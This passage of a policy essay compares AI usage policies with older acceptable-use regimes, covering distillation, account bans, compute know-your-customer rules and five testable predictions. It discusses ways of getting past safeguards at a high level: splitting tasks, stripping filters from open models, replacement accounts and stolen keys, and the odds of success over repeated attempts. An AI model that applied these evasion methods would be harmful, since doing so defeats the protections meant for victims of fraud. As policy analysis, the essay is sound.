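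By 2026 Chinese researchers had less need for an American licence. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese labs now publish their models' weights, and that developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March. Prominent US developers have also built products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

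Chinese military researchers have also trained domestic systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried by MyJoyOnline. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* warns that such models may lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic likewise says that its safeguards don't carry over, and that in its own experiments a distilled model gained dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied answers contained little about either. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress this danger, but banning a lab's accounts can't stop other people from using a model that the lab has already trained on Claude's answers and published.

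## What does the record predict for AI usage policies?

The record from older services suggests that an AI usage policy will work best where the developer can refuse a harmful request, and worst where the offender can get the same answer elsewhere. The table compares five services on the points that mattered most in that record. In the last column, a "use" means one domain, one rented server, one card sale or one answer from a model.

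| Service | What the provider sees | Can it act before harm? | Replacement cost | Alternative suppliers | Who pays for failure | Harm per undetected use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names | The name, contact details and payment | Seldom, except by checking batches | A few dollars | Over 1,000 registrars | Victims | From nothing to a victim's savings |
| Cloud | The account, payment and traffic, but seldom the content | Mainly at sign-up | Tens of dollars, or a stolen login | Hundreds of hosts | Victims | The same, plus attacks on other networks |
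| Card payments | The application, sales and disputes | At the application, and by holding back takings | Days or weeks, plus the held-back money | Few banks for known high-risk sellers | Often the acquirer or merchant | The price of a sale, which a bank may refund |
| Hosted AI models | Requests and answers, but not their purpose | Yes, by refusing | Low for an ordinary account, higher for vetted access | Few for the hardest tasks, many for easy ones | Mostly victims | Usually almost nothing, rarely very large |
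| Open-weight models | Nothing after the download | Only before release | Nothing, since the user keeps the copy | Many models, and unlimited copies | Victims | Whatever the model makes possible |

### Hosted models

Unlike a registrar or a cloud company, the developer of a hosted model sees what the customer is asking for and can refuse it before anyone loses money. This is the best reason to expect AI usage policies to control misuse better than the older acceptable use policies did.

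But the developer has to guess what the user will do with the answer. Henderson and Lemley ask how anyone could stop a model from writing a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one. A bank's real reminder about an expired card and a phisher's copy can match word for word, because the phisher adds the false link later. Offenders can also split a task into parts, as attackers did with Claude in September 2025.

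A banned user can easily regain ordinary access to an AI service by opening a new account or going through a proxy service. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* reports that attackers in the cloud likewise open, use and abandon accounts before anyone can investigate them. Vetted access, such as Anthropic's programme for security professionals, is harder to regain because a banned user has to get a new application approved.

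The number of alternative suppliers depends on the task. Only a few companies have the best models for long, difficult work such as a hacking campaign, so an offender banned by all of them would lose something valuable. Writing a convincing phishing email is much easier, and many models can do it.

AI developers usually pay little when their safeguards fail. US law lets cardholders challenge any unauthorized charge above $50, and Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, note that this gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security. No comparable rule makes AI developers refund people who lose money to scams written with their models' help. In 2024 Klyman found that the EU's AI Act required developers to disclose their acceptable use policies but not to enforce them. China required them to act against illegal use, for example by warning users or suspending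 service.

Most undetected misuse of AI does almost no harm, since a single phishing email usually fails, but a few cases could do a great deal. Anderljung and Hazell describe a 2021 test in which two researchers changed a drug-discovery program so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In a few hours on a 2015 laptop, it listed over 40,000, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents such as VX. Somebody would still have to make and spread the poison, but one fraudulent domain name could hardly contribute to that much harm.

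### Open-weight models

The researchers had built the toxin program from public data and software, so there was no account to close. There is also no account to close when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer. But large models need many chips, so some users have to rent servers, and a cloud company could still cut them off.

The developer can act only before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 did with sexual images. It can also add a filter or train the model to refuse, but users can undo these measures. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could turn off the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code. Researchers are trying to make models harder to retrain for harmful purposes. But Henderson and Lemley cite work showing that someone with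 full access and unlimited resources can always break such safeguards.

Open-weight models also limit how long a hosted developer's restrictions are useful. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones. If the gap is eight months, a hosted developer that blocks a dangerous capability delays its spread by about eight months, or longer if open-weight developers block it too. Software companies could use that time to fix security flaws. The delay helps much less if nobody can prepare a defence.

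### One success or thousands

Suppose a developer stops 95 per cent of harmful requests. A fraud group that asks for 100,000 personalised messages gets 5,000. If one message in 1,000 works, the group defrauds 5 people instead of 100.

Someone who needs only one dangerous answer has much better odds. If that person can make 50 independent attempts, all of them fail with probability 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, so

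chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

| Requests stopped | Fraud that remains | Chance of one success in 50 attempts | Chance of one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 5% | 63% |

A safeguard that nearly eliminates mass fraud can be almost useless against a determined person who needs only one answer. To keep that person's chance of success below 10 per cent over 50 attempts, the developer would have to block about 99.8 per cent of their requests.

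In practice, the attempts are rarely independent. If a filter detects a topic however the user words the request, fifty rewordings help little more than one. For example, if 90 per cent of offenders never get past the filter and the other 10 per cent have a method that works half the time, the filter stops 95 per cent of requests on average, but only about 10 per cent of offenders ever succeed, even with 50 attempts each.

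Offenders can also learn from their failures, like the lab that tested thousands of ways to extract Claude's reasoning. A fraud group that scaled up whatever worked would therefore lose much less than 95 per cent of its messages to the safeguard. It could also send 20 times as many requests if the developer let it.

Bans limit the number of attempts. If the developer closes an account after three blocked requests, an offender with one account has a 14 per cent chance of success, again assuming independence. With 1,000 dollars to spend on accounts that cost 50 dollars each, the offender gets 60 attempts and a 95 per cent chance. If accounts cost 500 dollars, the same budget buys six attempts and a 26 per cent chance. A better filter that stops 99 per cent of requests would leave a 45 per cent chance at the 50-dollar price. Making replacement accounts more expensive can therefore reduce the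 chance of success more than improving the filter, but it doesn't affect someone who finds stolen API keys for free.

### When to restrict what a model can do

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to deal with misuse later, by limiting the harm or punishing the offender, because more is known about the case by then. They favour restricting a model's capabilities or access to them when later measures would not be enough, the possible harm is large, and the restriction affects few lawful uses. They compare the benefit and cost of a restriction with a formula, which in simplified form is

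benefit ÷ cost = (misuses ÷ lawful uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ value per lawful use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of lawful uses wrongly caught)

The full version also accounts for restrictions that only partly prevent a use. A result above 1 means the restriction prevents more harm than it causes.

Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of misuses and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of lawful requests, each worth a dollar to the user. Suppose also that there is one request for a phishing email for every 1,000 lawful requests, and that each such email does a dollar of harm on average. For every 1,000 lawful requests, the filter blocks ten, which costs lawful users $10, and prevents an average of 90 cents of harm, so lawful users lose about eleven times what potential victims save.

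If there is one request for help with a weapon for every 10 million lawful requests, and its expected harm is 100,000 dollars, the result is 0.9, so even this filter isn't quite worthwhile. But a filter that looks only for weapons would seldom block an unrelated request, such as one for a wedding speech. If it wrongly blocked 0.01 per cent of lawful requests instead of 1 per cent, the result would be 90. A severe harm can therefore justify a restriction, but only if the restriction rarely blocks lawful requests.

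Anderljung and Hazell reach a similar conclusion about phishing. They warn that a model can't easily tell a phishing email from a marketing one, and suggest that developers log suspicious requests and investigate users who make many of them. Anthropic caught the September 2025 campaign this way, after refusals had failed. For toxins, Anderljung and Hazell would filter the answers and let legitimate researchers apply for access, much as Anthropic now does for some work in biology.

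A restriction by one developer may only move misuse to other models, as happened when Zhipu gave up on copying Fable and turned to others. Preventing grave harms therefore requires similar restrictions at every developer whose model could be used to cause them, including developers that release their model weights.

### Checking who rents the computers

Another proposal is to check the companies that rent enough computing power to build a powerful model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommends that the US government require compute providers, mainly cloud companies, to make these checks. They would start at roughly the amount of computation used to train the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. A cloud company can estimate a customer's total from the chip-hours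 it bills, without looking at the customer's data.

Above the threshold, the company would verify the customer's registration, directors and ultimate owners, and ask what the computing power was for. It would report high-risk customers to the government and might have to refuse some. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, extend the idea to American customers and suggest that cloud companies also help enforce AI regulations. They expect a provider could learn to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. The provider can't normally see what data went into the model or which safety tests the developer ran.

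Egan and Heim draw on the experience of banks, which had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers split their payments to stay below the limit. Many banks also ignored the reporting rules until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. AI developers could similarly divide a project between several cloud companies. Egan and Heim want those companies to share information to catch this, but warn that American competition law may restrict such sharing.

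Much of the criticism of identity checks concerns the broader rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, which covered foreign cloud customers of any size. *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), by the presidential advisory committee NSTAC, found that such checks would be unlikely to reduce abuse. According to The Record, the report also argued that skilled state hackers would easily evade the checks, and that the checks could help Chinese cloud companies. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) expected offenders to use stolen payment details, shell companies or verified accounts bought from criminals.

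Cost was another objection. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), the hosting industry's trade association, cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, while the Commerce Department had estimated $39. The coalition's members would have to pay for the checks, and a bank's review may be more thorough than a host's needs to be.

Checking customers is much more practical for large training runs than for ordinary servers. A $500 review would equal 14 months' rent for the MaxiDed customer with a $35-a-month virtual server. For a company that spends $50 million on training a model, even a $4,500 review would add less than 0.01 per cent to the cost. Few customers need that much computing power, and those who do can't easily replace it at short notice.

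However, the same threshold would miss most of the misuse on record. Egan and Heim acknowledge that smaller models can also be dangerous, as the toxin program was. The activist with stolen Claude keys did not train a model. Funnull's use of intermediaries also supports the critics' prediction that offenders will find someone else to pass the check. A check on model builders could reveal who is developing a powerful model, but it would do little to prevent misuse by that model's users.

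The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) recommends that cloud companies run joint programmes against abuse instead. The Funnull case is good evidence for this approach, because Funnull rented from several companies and each saw only part of its network. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, supported the Commerce Department's aim but objected to reporting subscribers' information to the government.

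The 2024 proposal had not become law by March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In November 2026 the department took a different approach, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that serves Chinese-owned companies, or companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, above a set limit. The limit is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

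The rule addresses one of the weaknesses in bank reporting by counting linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it just by spreading a customer's work across them. The rule also depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company is based, but a supplier may not know who the parent is if the customer hides behind a shell company, as MiniMax allegedly did. Because the limit applies to capacity rather than total use, a customer could stay below it for years and still do a great deal of computing.

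Congress is also considering milder measures. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). An October bill would have NIST, the federal standards agency, develop guidance against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Voluntary reports could help companies that already want to act, but they would probably do little to change the others, judging by the Dutch host that ignored most complaints.

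### Whom do usage policies protect?

Critics argue that usage policies mainly protect the developer. Klyman notes that developers decide for themselves what counts as acceptable use and sometimes use their policies to exclude competitors. If self-interest drives enforcement, developers would probably pursue copying harder than fraud, as banks pursued phishing pages harder than anyone pursued illegal pharmacies.

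The published figures partly fit this view. Anthropic has counted about 190 million exchanges by Chinese labs it accused of copying Claude, but it has published no comparable total for scams. However, millions of requests from one lab are easier to count than a few from each scammer. Self-interest also doesn't explain Anthropic's costly refusal to drop its remaining limits for the US Defense Department.

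Strict enforcement can also keep researchers from studying models, Klyman warns, and burden other lawful users. Identity checks are a recent example of this burden. Anthropic asks some Claude users to give a selfie and a physical government-issued ID to a company called Persona, and does not accept photocopies or student cards. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* reports that a check may be part of a routine review, so users may be asked for documents even if they have done nothing wrong.

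A false account costs more if its seller has to find a real person with a passport. But an honest user may have no accepted document or not want to send one. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warned that compulsory identity checks on cloud customers would create large stores of personal data, which governments could demand and hackers could steal. The same concern applies to AI users. Providers could limit the problem by checking only users who want risky capabilities, where one undetected use could do the most harm.

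### Five predictions

These predictions apply the older record to AI, and the thresholds are judgements.

1. False accounts will stay cheap. Anthropic has not said what share of users it will check, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*, and resellers can also use stolen keys. Researchers could record the median advertised price of a ready-made Claude account in January and December 2027. If the price at least doubles, the prediction is wrong.

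2. Persistent testers will usually beat a safeguard that stops 95 per cent of single attempts. A testing institute could give 100 skilled people 50 attempts each. Independent attempts would produce about 92 successes, while the example in which most people never get past the filter would produce about 10. Because testers learn from their failures, at least 50 should succeed. Fewer than 50 would refute the prediction.

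3. Mass bans will keep catching lawful users. Anthropic granted 11 per cent of appeals in early 2026, up from about 3 per cent when it banned far fewer accounts. If it bans more than 5 million accounts in each half of 2027, it should grant more than 5 per cent of appeals in both periods. A lower rate in either would refute the prediction.

4. Chinese-owned companies will keep their rented computing power just below the new US limit. By the end of 2027, at least twice as many data centres should provide them with 10 to 12 million units as with 12 to 14 million. A smaller ratio would refute the prediction. The Commerce Department could investigate this, although staying below the limit is not in itself illegal.

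5. Open-weight licences will remain largely unenforced in court. By the end of 2028, no American court will have awarded a developer damages or an injunction solely because a user broke a licence's rules on harmful use. A single such judgment would refute the prediction.
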